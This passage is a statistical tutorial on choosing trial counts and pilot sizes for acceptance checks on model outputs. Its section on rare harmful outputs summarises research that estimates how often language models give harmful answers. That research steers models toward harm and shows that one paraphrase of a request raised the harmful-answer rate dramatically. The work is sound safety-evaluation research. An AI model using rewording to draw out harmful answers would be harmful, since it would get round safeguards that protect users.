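A positive bound can still be too small to use. One acceptance in 59 proposals gives L = 0.0009, about a twentieth of the observed share. A more practical aim is for L to be at least half the observed share, which requires nine acceptances with Clopper–Pearson. At an observed share of 0.05, this means 180 proposals with Clopper–Pearson and 2,397 with Hoeffding.

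Thulin gives a similar calculation for two-sided intervals. If the true rate is 0.05 and the developer wants a 95% interval with an expected width of 0.05, Clopper–Pearson needs 329 observations. Hoeffding's inequality would need 2,952.

### When no proposal passes

If X is zero, the only valid lower bound is L = 0. Suppose a formula gave some positive number c after a pilot with no acceptances. If the true A were far smaller than c, almost every pilot would end with no acceptances, and the formula would almost always give a number above A. Since A might be arbitrarily small, no positive c is safe. With L = 0, δ/L is infinite, so passing the check gives the developer no numerical guarantee.

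The pilot does give an upper bound. The largest A that would still produce no acceptances with probability β satisfies (1 − A)^M = β, so

U = 1 − β^(1/M) ≈ ln(1/β)/M.

For β = 0.05, ln(1/β) is almost exactly 3, which is why statisticians call 3/M the rule of three. After 200 rejections in a row, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the check passes at most 1.5% of proposals.

If the budget can support a run that yields only a few hundred accepted outputs per hundred thousand proposals, an acceptance rate of up to 1.5% may be tolerable and a larger pilot is worthwhile. Otherwise, the developer can improve the proposals or relax the check, then run a new pilot. An empty pilot isn't strong evidence that A is zero, because when A = 0.01, about 13% of pilots of 200 proposals contain no acceptances.

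### Drawing until enough proposals pass

Choosing M in advance requires a guess at A, and a poor guess produces either too few acceptances or an unnecessarily large pilot. Alternatively, we can fix the number of acceptances, r, and draw proposals until r of them have been accepted. Statisticians call this inverse sampling. The total number of proposals, N, is then random and averages r/A.

With inverse sampling, the estimate r/N typically differs from A by a fraction of about √((1 − A)/r), which is never more than 1/√r. With r = 100, the typical error is therefore at most about 10% of A, whether A is 0.5 or 0.005. A smaller A requires a larger sample. This agrees with a general rule Abraham cites for simulation, that estimating a small probability A to within a relative error ρ takes about 1/(Aρ²) samples.

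The Clopper–Pearson formula applies unchanged. The r-th acceptance arrives within the first n proposals exactly when those n proposals contain at least r acceptances. The two events have the same probability, so L is again the β-quantile of Beta(r, N − r + 1). The table shows how far L falls below the observed rate r/N at β = 0.05.

| Acceptances required | L as a share of r/N | Average proposals if A = 0.05 | Average proposals if A = 0.01 |
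|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 39% | 100 | 500 |
| 9 | at least 52% | 180 | 900 |
| 20 | at least 66% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 100 | at least 84% | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Going from 5 acceptances to 20 raises the bound by about two thirds. Going from 20 to 100 raises it by only about another quarter and takes about five times as many samples, so 20 seems a reasonable target for most checks.

Watts and Sokol sampled this way in their maths experiment, with r = 1,000 and N = 2,405. If the attempts were independent, the formula gives L = 0.399 at β = 0.05, just below the observed rate of 0.416.

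If no output can pass, sampling until there are r acceptances never ends. A developer should therefore also set a maximum number of proposals and, if sampling reaches it before r acceptances, use the ordinary formula with the acceptances so far. The guarantee still holds because the possible results can be ranked from best (r acceptances in the first r proposals) to worst (no acceptances by the maximum), and L always comes from the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed. The developer must choose r and the maximum in advance.

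### Rare harmful outputs

Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They count harmful answers instead of acceptances, and the rate is often very low. They can use an upper bound to say how large the risk could be, and a positive lower bound to show that it exists.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, tried plain sampling with Clopper–Pearson intervals on four prompts, each with ten combinations of settings. The models were Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B. None of the 40 runs produced a harmful answer, so the lower bound was always zero. The upper bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.284.

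Those intervals are wide mainly because each run had a small budget of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The upper bounds imply that each run contained only about 11 to 95 answers, too few for any method based on counting to reliably find a rate of one in a thousand.

Plain sampling finds harmful answers to many more requests when more samples are drawn. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models and drew 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

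Even 10,000 draws leave considerable uncertainty about a rare event. Ten harmful answers give an estimated rate of 0.001, with a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The interval's width relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of harmful answers.

#### Guided search

Nazeri and colleagues obtain positive lower bounds by adding up probabilities instead of counting samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method searches the tree of possible answers, which branches at each token. It assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so when the search finds a harmful beginning, it can count the probability of every answer that starts that way. The total over all harmful branches found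 so far can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer.

The tree is far too large to search completely. To decide where to look, the method compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then favours branches that resemble the harmful ones and are fairly likely. If the guidance is poor, the search finds less, but the total is still a valid lower bound. The result has no sampling error, so there is no β.

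With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a positive lower bound in 38 of the 40 runs. The highest of these bounds was about 1.3 in a million and the lowest was below 10⁻³³. They prove harmful answers are possible but give little information about how common such answers are. In the run with the highest lower bound, the plain Clopper–Pearson upper bound was 0.1, so the true rate could be anywhere in a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

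Three of the four experiments also used a crude definition of harm, counting an answer as harmful if it contained any term from a short list. The bound is exact for that definition, but in one experiment an answer that warned against hacking counted as harmful because it then named a listed software package.

A developer could use this method to bound A only in special cases. It requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide, and a verdict that depends only on the text. In the check with K trials, the same proposal can pass one time and fail another, so a developer who found a promising proposal would need a lower bound on its chance of passing as well as the probability that the model generates it.

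#### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, and sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model makes a hundred times more likely counts as one hundredth of an answer. On average, the weighted share of harmful answers equals the original model's rate.

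The method matched plain sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around one in ten thousand from 500 answers. These estimates don't come with a guaranteed lower bound. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply, because a weighted answer is not simply a pass or fail. Hoeffding's inequality requires a limit on the weights. One exists when the sampling mixes the altered and original models, but it can be very large. If each model contributes half of every token's probability, the weight can double at each token, reaching about a million after 20 tokens.

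Angell and colleagues used the faster estimates to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, one paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A tight bound on the rate for one wording may therefore be useless for another with the same meaning.

#### Waiting for the first unsafe output

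Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count the answers a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. This is inverse sampling with r = 1. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, this count, T, has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p.

Davidov and colleagues aim to predict, for a new prompt, a number of answers that T will reach or exceed with 90% probability. They first train a model to predict T from the prompt, then correct its predictions on a separate set of prompts. For many of those prompts, the budget runs out before an unsafe answer appears, so they know only that T is greater than the number of answers drawn. They adapt methods from medical research, where the same problem arises when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

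Their correction requires that the answer budget for each prompt not depend on the answers. The budget can depend on the prompt, which allows a more efficient design. A budget below the predicted waiting time is too small to test the prediction, and a budget above it is wasteful. The method therefore randomly gives each prompt either a budget equal to its predicted waiting time, up to a cap, or no budget at all. It then gives the selected prompts more weight to make up for those left out.

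Davidov and colleagues tested this on 99,442 sentence openings from a toxicity dataset, using Llama 3.2 1B, an automatic toxicity classifier and about 30 million generated answers. Their method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget they tried. A simpler scheme, in which budgets didn't depend on the prompt, gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The 90% is an average over prompts. It may not hold for a particular prompt, or for the group of prompts with the longest predicted waiting times, so it can't replace a separate guarantee for each prompt. The method also gives the wrong kind of bound for δ/A. A long wait means a low rate, so a lower bound on the wait corresponds to an upper bound on the rate. If "unsafe" were replaced with "accepted", the method would predict the minimum number of proposals a developer should expect to need. To obtain L, the developer would need an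 upper bound on the wait, and a limited budget can't provide one for prompts where nothing has passed.

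## Computing the number of trials

Once the pilot has given L, the developer still has to find how many trials make δ/L small enough. This number depends on L, the margin η, and how many bad proposals the developer can tolerate.

### The published rule and a general formula

In the appendix that describes the pilot, Lingam and colleagues choose K, η or both so that

e^(−2Kη²) ≤ L.

This only keeps the limit on the share of bad proposals at or below 100%. Their more cautious option uses L/2, which lowers the limit to 50%.

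Both are special cases of one formula. Let ρ be the largest share of bad proposals that the developer will tolerate among those accepted. The requirement is δ/L ≤ ρ, or e^(−2Kη²) ≤ ρL. Taking logarithms and solving for K gives

K ≥ ln(1/(ρL)) / (2η²).

The published rule corresponds to ρ = 1 and the cautious option to ρ = 0.5. With K rounded up to a whole number, we have confidence 1 − β that at most a share ρ of the accepted distribution has q ≤ τ − η. All of β comes from the pilot.

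Engineers have long used the same calculation to decide how many simulations of a system to run. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) traces the binomial form of the inequality to a 1959 result by Okamoto and solves it for the number of runs, k ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the permitted error and δ the probability of exceeding it. The 2 inside the logarithm covers estimates that are too high or too low. A check only has to guard against bad proposals scoring too high, so it can drop the 2, which saves about nine trials at a margin of 0.2.

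### A worked example

Suppose τ = 0.8 and η = 0.2, so a proposal is bad if its q is 0.6 or less. Suppose also that the developer runs a pilot of 200 proposals, with the same K as the final check because A depends on K, and 60 pass. Hoeffding's inequality with β = 0.05 then gives L = 0.2135.

For at most 5% bad proposals, the formula gives

K ≥ ln(1/(0.05 × 0.2135)) / (2 × 0.2²) = 4.540 / 0.08 = 56.75,

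so the check needs 57 trials per proposal. The table compares this with the two published options. The guaranteed mean is the lower limit on the average q of accepted proposals, (τ − η)(1 − δ/L).

| Target ρ | K | δ | δ/L | Guaranteed mean at η = 0.2 | Guaranteed mean at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (published rule) | 20 | 20.2% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 (cautious option) | 28 | 10.6% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
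| 0.05 | 57 | 1.05% | 4.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At the margin used to calculate K, the published rule guarantees a mean only slightly above zero, and it is above zero only because K rounds up from 19.3 to 20.

The same 20 trials give a much better guarantee with a wider margin. With η = 0.32, at most 7.8% of accepted proposals have a q of 0.48 or less, and the guaranteed mean rises to 0.44. The developer can widen the margin even after the pilot, because the limits hold for every margin at once.

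We can satisfy the rule by raising K, which means running more trials, or by raising η, which leaves the check unchanged but lowers the standard for calling a proposal bad.

### What drives the number up

The logarithm in the formula splits into two parts:

K ≥ ln(1/ρ)/(2η²) + ln(1/L)/(2η²).

In the example, the 5% target accounts for 37.4 trials and the acceptance rate for 19.3. Halving either ρ or L adds 8.7 trials. Dividing L by ten raises K from 57 to 86, and lowering the target from 5% to 1% raises it from 57 to 77.

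Being cautious about the pilot therefore adds few trials. A developer who suspects that L is too high by a factor of two can plan for L/2 and run 66 trials instead of 57.

It also limits how many trials a better confidence bound can save. The next table gives K for a 5% target, using the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds computed from the earlier pilots of 200 proposals.

| Accepted in the pilot | K with Hoeffding's L | K with Clopper–Pearson's L |
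|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 |
| 20 | 92 | 72 |
| 5 | no valid K | 96 |

The better bound reduces the number of trials per proposal by only two when there are 60 acceptances, but when there are only five, the other bound can't be used to compute a number of trials at all.

The margin has a much larger effect, because K grows with 1/η². The share of successes in K trials typically strays from q by an amount proportional to 1/√K, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many trials. With L = 0.2135 and a 5% target:

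| Margin η | A proposal is bad if q is at most | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 228 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 909 |

### A sharper false-pass bound

The values of K so far come from Hoeffding's inequality. Using the fact that trials have only two outcomes reduces K considerably.

Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, derives both Hoeffding's form and a tighter one for binomial data. Let S be the number of successes in K trials of a proposal with success probability p. For any t > 0, S reaches Kτ exactly when e^(tS) reaches e^(tKτ). Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, which gives

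P(S ≥ Kτ) ≤ e^(−tKτ) × E[e^(tS)].

Because the trials are independent, the average on the right is (1 − p + pe^t)^K. Choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

P(S ≥ Kτ) ≤ [(p/τ)^τ × ((1 − p)/(1 − τ))^(1−τ)]^K.

This is the relative-entropy Chernoff bound, used earlier to calculate L. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.8, the expression in square brackets is 0.9125. Hoeffding's bound replaces the exact average with a simpler upper limit, which here is e^(−0.08), or 0.9231. Each extra trial therefore reduces the Chernoff bound by 8.7% and Hoeffding's by 7.7%. For the 5% target, using the Chernoff bound instead of Hoeffding's reduces K from 57 to 50.

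A computer can skip the inequalities and add up the binomial probabilities for the worst case, a bad proposal with q exactly τ − η:

δ_exact = P(Binomial(K, τ − η) ≥ ⌈Kτ⌉),

where ⌈Kτ⌉ means Kτ rounded up to a whole number. In the example, δ_exact must be at most ρL = 0.05 × 0.2135, or 1.07%. The smallest K that achieves this is 29, about half of what Hoeffding's inequality requires. The Python call `scipy.stats.binom.sf(23, 29, 0.6)` gives the probability of 24 or more successes in 29 trials, which is 0.80%. Hoeffding's bound for 29 trials is 9.8%.

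The Chernoff bound accounts for little of this difference because it omits a factor that shrinks roughly like 1/√K. At 50 trials it gives 1.03%, while the exact probability is 0.22%. For a developer who has already run 57 trials, the exact false-pass probability is about 0.07%, which limits bad proposals to about 0.3% of those accepted, compared with 4.9% from Hoeffding.

#### Why one more trial can make the check weaker

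With exact probabilities, 29 trials are enough, but 30 are not.

| K | Successes required | Failures allowed | Exact false-pass bound | At most 1.07%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 22 | 5 | 1.55% | no |
| 28 | 23 | 5 | 1.11% | no |
| 29 | 24 | 5 | 0.80% | yes |
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 1.72% | no |
| 31 | 25 | 6 | 1.26% | no |
| 32 | 26 | 6 | 0.91% | yes |
| 33 | 27 | 6 | 0.66% | yes |
| 34 | 28 | 6 | 0.48% | yes |
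| 35 | 28 | 7 | 1.02% | yes |

A threshold of 0.8 allows one failure for every five trials. From 25 to 29 trials, the check allows five failures, so each extra trial makes passing harder. At 30 trials it allows six, and passing becomes easier again. Both 29 and 30 trials require 24 successes, so the effective threshold falls from 0.828 to 0.8.

The same jumps make ordinary experiments harder to plan. The documentation for the statistics software SAS describes an airline that wants to show that a new schedule has cut its rate of late arrivals below the previous 30%. If the true rate is now 20%, a sample of 119 flights gives an 80.4% chance of detecting the improvement. With 122 flights the chance falls to 76.2%, and it stays above 80% only with 130 or more.

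A developer can choose either the smallest K that works or the smallest K that works along with every larger K. The second choice is safer if trials might be added later.

| Target ρ | K from Hoeffding | Smallest exact K | Every K works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 57 | 29 | 32 |

All of these use L = 0.2135, although in practice each check would need its own pilot.

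The relative saving shrinks as the target becomes stricter, from a factor of five in the first row to two in the last. For extremely small targets, Hoeffding's bound would require only about 14% more trials than the exact calculation, because the exponential rates then dominate. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (*What Are the Odds?*, 2024) found a similar pattern when estimating the probabilities in models of random systems. Clopper–Pearson intervals and corrected Wilson intervals needed fewer samples than Hoeffding intervals in all their comparisons. When they required narrow intervals, the saving was smaller at an error probability of 0.001 than at 0.1.

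The exact calculation relies on the same assumptions as Hoeffding's inequality for these trials, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's looser bound when choosing K, the number of runs to pay for. Hoeffding's formula is still useful for a first estimate and for seeing how K depends on L, ρ and η.

### Choosing the passing threshold

In the Hoeffding formula, the threshold τ affects K only through L. If η stays fixed, raising τ by 0.1 raises the guaranteed quality level τ − η by 0.1, but fewer proposals pass.

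In the earlier example with five strategies, raising τ from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly halved A. Halving L adds about nine trials at a margin of 0.2, which is a smaller loss than accepting only half as many proposals.

A developer can often enforce a stricter quality standard with fewer trials by raising the threshold than by narrowing the margin. Suppose the developer wants to treat any proposal with a q of 0.7 or less as bad. Keeping τ at 0.8 requires a margin of 0.1 and 228 trials. If τ rises to 0.9, the margin can stay at 0.2, and Hoeffding's formula would require only 83 trials even if the higher threshold reduced L to an eighth of its former value.

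A high threshold also rejects some good proposals. In the worked example, a proposal with q = 0.8 passes the 24-out-of-29 check only 46% of the time. More trials don't help much, because the threshold is about equal to the proposal's own success probability, so its chance of passing stays close to one half.

Factories face the same choice when they inspect batches of goods. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a plan in which an inspector examines 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. A batch with 1% defective items passes 99.8% of the time, and one with 12% passes 11.5% of the time. To design such a plan, the inspector picks a good quality level and a bad one, decides how often each should pass, and solves two binomial equations for the sample size and the number of defective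 items allowed. The equations can't be solved directly, but a computer can search for a solution.

In a check on model outputs, the batch is the proposal and its items are the trials. The developer specifies one success probability at which a proposal should be rejected and another at which it should be kept, and the calculation gives K and τ. Cancer researchers use such designs to decide whether to test a new treatment in a large trial. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) lists precomputed designs. The table below shows two of them alongside the 24-out-of-29 check and a check that requires nine successes in a row.

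| Successes required | Share required | Chance of passing at q = 0.6 | Chance of passing at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 1.01% | 13% |
| 24 of 29 | 0.83 | 0.80% | 46% |
| 42 of 55 | 0.76 | at most 1% | at least 80% |
| 52 of 70 | 0.74 | at most 1% | at least 90% |

All four options keep the false-pass probability below the example's 1.07% limit, provided L is at least 0.2135 for the check. They differ in how many good proposals they reject. Nine trials with no failures may be enough if the model produces strong proposals easily, but if good proposals are scarce, 55 or 70 trials with a lower threshold will keep far more of them.

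A'Hern's designs use exact probabilities because the normal approximation can miss the target error rates in small samples. To distinguish a 20% response rate from 5%, one standard method gives a sample size of 34 patients, targeting a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting the better treatment. A'Hern found that, with the best cut-off, this design has a false-positive rate of 3% and only an 84% chance of detection. The exact design needs 38 patients.

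### What the ExecTune experiments tested

Lingam and colleagues proved their guarantee while developing a training method, and their experiments measure how well that method works. In the experiments, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes hints for Claude 3.5 Haiku on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for Claude 3 Haiku on the coding benchmarks KodCode and HumanEval.

The small model first learns to imitate strategies that worked, then is trained by reinforcement learning on the hints it writes. A hint in the wrong format earns no reward. Other hints earn more if the larger model succeeds with them and if a judge model rates them useful, and less if the larger model does worse than it would have alone.

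The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| Haiku with three similar solved problems | 75.97 | 75.25 | 68.67 |
| Hints from the untrained small model | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Hints after imitation only | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
| Hints from an Advisor model | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
| Hints after both stages | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
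| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

The Advisor row uses a rival method from *How to Train Your Advisor*, which also trains small models to advise a larger model whose weights are inaccessible. The paper reports results on newer models, including a 71% improvement for GPT-5 on a benchmark of tax rules. Both Haiku models date from 2024, so ExecTune's gains may differ in size on current models.

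The gains over Haiku alone are large, at 22.67 points on GSM8K and 15.31 on KodCode. Some comparisons are less decisive. The lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on KodCode amounts to one or two problems out of about 200. On GSM8K, the small model alone solves 73.39% of problems, more than Claude 3.5 Haiku does, so part of the gain there could come from the adviser being better at the task than the model it advises.

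Lingam and colleagues report no K, τ, η or M, so these results don't test the rule for choosing K. They accept a coding strategy if the resulting program passes its tests, which suggests that one successful attempt was enough for a strategy to enter the training data.

The acceptance check also directly affects only the first stage. Training the small model on accepted strategies adds 7.59 points on GSM8K and 4.17 on KodCode, about a third and a quarter of the total gains. We can't tell how much of these gains comes from the check, because the results tables include no model trained on unfiltered strategies. Training on any of Claude Sonnet 4.5's strategies might have helped.

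Having the strong model rewrite failed strategies also breaks the rule, because each rewrite gives a bad strategy another chance to pass. If one success is enough and rewriting doesn't improve a strategy with q = 0.5, that strategy passes within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

A small change to the calculation can allow for this. Suppose the developer permits at most R drafts per problem, runs a complete new set of K trials on each, and stops at the first one that passes. The probability that a bad draft passes at some point is at most Rδ. If A now means the share of these sequences that end in an accepted strategy, the limit on the share of bad strategies is Rδ/A, and the formula becomes

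K ≥ ln(R/(ρL)) / (2η²).

The pilot must then use M independent sequences, each with one verdict. In the worked example, allowing three drafts raises K from 57 to 71 if L stays the same. Rewriting should raise L because a problem has more chances to end in an accepted strategy, and a threefold increase in L would cancel the extra trials exactly.

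## Estimating again after the check has changed

The worked example in the last section assumed that the pilot and the final check used the same number of trials. In the published rule, the developer calculates K from the pilot's result, so the two numbers will usually differ. Lingam and colleagues combine δ ≤ L with L ≤ A to conclude that δ ≤ A. If K has changed, L is a bound on the acceptance rate of the old check, but the conclusion is about the new one. To distinguish them, A(K) will denote the acceptance rate with K trials.

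### A counterexample

Suppose τ = 0.8, η = 0.1 and every proposal has q = 0.7. Every proposal is then bad, because its q equals τ − η. In a pilot with K = 5, a proposal needs at least four successes to pass, which happens with probability 52.8%. If 106 of 200 proposals pass, Hoeffding's inequality with β = 0.05 gives L = 0.443, which is a correct lower bound on A(5).

To limit bad proposals to 10% of those accepted, the formula gives

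K ≥ ln(1/(0.1 × 0.443)) / (2 × 0.1²) = 155.8,

so the developer runs 156 trials per proposal. A proposal now needs 125 successes, and with q = 0.7 it gets them only 0.29% of the time. The calculation promises at most 10% bad proposals, but all of the accepted ones are bad.

| K | True A(K) | δ | δ/L, with L from the pilot at K = 5 | δ/A(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.8% | 90.5% | 204% | 170% |
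| 20 | 23.8% | 67.0% | 151% | 280% |
| 50 | 7.9% | 36.8% | 83% | 470% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 13.5% | 31% | 820% |
| 156 | 0.29% | 4.4% | 10% | 1,500% |

As K grows, δ/L falls towards the target while the ratio that matters, δ/A(K), rises. Almost every pilot of this population would lead to a false guarantee, however small the developer made β, so the failure is not due to an unlucky pilot.

Running another pilot at K = 156 reveals the problem, but putting its result back into the formula doesn't solve it. The new pilot of 200 has no acceptances about 56% of the time. If it has one acceptance, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.00026 and the formula gives 529 trials, at which A is below 1.3 in a million. The calculation never converges because there are no good proposals to find, however many trials are run.

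A developer would probably notice if the acceptance rate fell from one in two to one in 350, but a less extreme case is easier to miss. If 1% of the proposals always succeed and the rest have q = 0.7, the pilot at K = 5 looks almost the same. The final check then accepts 1.3% of proposals, and 22% of the accepted ones are bad.

### When the old pilot still holds

The margin η isn't part of the test, so changing it doesn't affect which proposals pass, and A and L stay the same. This half of the published rule is therefore sound.

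L also remains valid if the new check is easier, meaning that any series of trials that passed the old check would also pass the new one. The developer can make the check easier by lowering τ at the same K, or by adding trials without raising the number of successes required, for example by going from 24 of 29 to 24 of 30. The developer must then recalculate δ, which will be larger.

For other changes, the size of the error depends on how many proposals have a q slightly below τ, since those pass short checks by luck. In the earlier example with five strategies, A falls only from 48.4% at K = 10 to 41.4% at K = 50. With a margin of 0.2, this drop changes the required K by about two trials. A developer can't tell from a short pilot which situation applies, so the guarantee needs a procedure that works in both.

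### Choosing K before the pilot

The simplest repair is to reverse the order:

1. Choose K and τ from the budget or from experience.
2. Run the pilot with exactly that check.
3. Calculate L at the full confidence error β.
4. Report δ/L, for as many margins as are useful.

The pilot takes M × K trials, and its guarantee is fully valid because nothing about the check depends on the pilot. However, the result may miss the target. In the counterexample, a developer who stayed with K = 5 could report only that at most 10% of accepted proposals have a q of 0.24 or less (0.33 or less with exact binomial probabilities).

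A large K makes a miss unlikely. The last section's worked example used τ = 0.8, η = 0.2 and a target of 5%. With those values, requiring 48 successes in 59 trials gives an exact false-pass probability of 0.039%, so the check meets the target whenever L is at least 0.78%. Five acceptances in a pilot of 200 are enough for L to reach that level. However, 59 trials per proposal is about twice the 29 that would be enough if L were 0.2135.

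### Running a second pilot

A developer who wants to avoid unnecessary trials can use one pilot to choose K and another to prove the guarantee. The first pilot only informs the choice of K, so it needs no confidence bound. It works best with few proposals and many trials on each, to show roughly how A changes with K. The second pilot uses fresh proposals and the chosen check, and L can be computed with the whole of β.

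For example, a first pilot of 40 proposals with 59 trials each takes 2,360 trials. If the results suggest that about 28% of proposals would pass a check with 29 trials, a second pilot of 200 proposals can use that check, which takes another 5,800 trials. If 56 of the 200 are accepted, L is about 0.23, well above the 0.16 required for the 5% target with this check. The two pilots take 8,160 trials in total, fewer than the 11,800 for a single pilot of 200 proposals at K = 59, and every later proposal needs 30 fewer trials.

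The second pilot must use new proposals. If the developer chose K because many of the first 40 proposals happened to pass at that K, reusing those 40 would tend to overestimate the acceptance rate.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, state the same principle for thresholds on a model's uncertainty. A single threshold chosen on separate data needs no correction, but comparing several thresholds on the certification data requires a correction.

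If the second pilot misses the target, the developer can still report the δ/L it gave. The developer can also try another K on another fresh pilot, but each attempt adds another chance of a false pass. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), n independent tests, each with error probability p, produce at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five attempts at 5% each can therefore bring the total chance of a false pass to 23%. A developer who expects retries can allow an error probability of β/2 for the first attempt, β/4 for the second and so on, which keeps the total below β however many attempts follow.

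### Reading several checks from one pilot

A long check contains shorter ones. If the developer runs 49 trials on each pilot proposal and records the outcomes in order, the first 29 show whether the proposal would have passed a 29-trial check. One pilot can therefore estimate A for several values of K:

1. Choose a grid of G settings in advance, each with its own K and τ.
2. Run the largest K on every pilot proposal.
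3. For each setting, count the acceptances and calculate L with confidence error β/G.
4. Use any setting for which δ/L meets the target.

The division by G comes from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each of the G bounds fails with probability at most β/G, so all of them hold with probability at least 1 − β. This is true even though the bounds share proposals and trials, because the union bound doesn't require independence. Since the guarantee covers all the bounds at once, the developer can look at all the results before choosing.

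The pilot requires M times the largest K, and the correction adds little because K depends on L only through its logarithm. With 60 acceptances in 200 and a 5% target, the Hoeffding formula gives 57 trials for a single setting, 59 for a grid of ten settings, and 61 for a grid of a hundred. The correction matters more when few proposals pass. With five acceptances in 200, dividing β by ten lowers the Clopper–Pearson bound from 0.0099 to 0.0054, which adds seven or eight trials in the formula.

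Comparing thresholds at a fixed K does not require dividing β among them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in the one-sided form that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, covers every point of a distribution at once with the same error probability that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single point. For a pilot of 200 at β = 0.05, subtracting 0.087 from the observed acceptance rate at each τ therefore gives lower bounds that are all valid simultaneously. Clopper–Pearson with a divided β is still tighter when there are only a few thresholds and the acceptance rate is low.

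#### What correction and splitting cost in practice

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured these effects on alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. Their system silences alarms it classifies as false, and they wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were real. They tested 885 combinations of two thresholds, using Clopper–Pearson bounds with the allowed error probability divided by 885.

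Selecting a policy from the full grid on one part of the calibration data and certifying it on the other succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs. Choosing a grid on the first part raised this to 8. Pooling both parts and correcting for all 885 combinations succeeded in 11 runs, and a grid of 59 thresholds succeeded in 14.

In their data, halving the sample hurt the results more than correcting for hundreds of candidates did. The same is likely for a developer with a small pilot, and a grid of five or ten settings needs a far smaller correction than theirs. A single pilot with a short grid therefore seems a better default than two pilots, unless long trials use so many resources that running the largest K on every pilot proposal is wasteful.

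### Testing settings in a fixed order

It is possible to compare several settings without dividing β at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting of a prediction system as a hypothesis to test. The null hypothesis is that the setting misses the target, and rejecting it certifies the setting. One of their procedures, fixed-sequence testing, works as follows for a check:

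1. List the settings in an order chosen without looking at the pilot.
2. For the first setting, calculate L at the full β. Certify the setting if δ/L meets the target.
3. Move to the next setting and do the same.
4. Stop at the first failure, and ignore every setting after it.

This needs no correction because the procedure can make a mistake only if it reaches and certifies the first setting in the list that truly misses the target. The test on that setting wrongly certifies it with probability at most β. If the test does not certify the setting, the procedure stops before any later setting can cause an error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) points out that the argument uses only this single test, so all the tests can share the same data.

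The order doesn't affect validity, but it determines whether the procedure finds anything. The following invented pilot has 200 proposals with 49 trials each, and again uses τ = 0.8, η = 0.2 and a 5% target. Each K is one less than a multiple of five, which avoids the jumps in the false-pass probability described earlier.

| K | Successes required | L needed | Accepted | L at β = 0.05 | L at β/5 |
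|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 40 | 2.1% | 13 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 44 | 36 | 3.4% | 13 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 39 | 32 | 5.7% | 14 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 34 | 28 | 9.5% | 15 | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 29 | 24 | 15.9% | 17 | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Starting from the largest K, the procedure certifies 49 and 44 trials and stops at 39. Dividing β across the grid certifies only 49, so with the fixed order every later proposal needs five fewer trials. The procedure certifies nothing if it starts from the smallest K, because it fails the first test.

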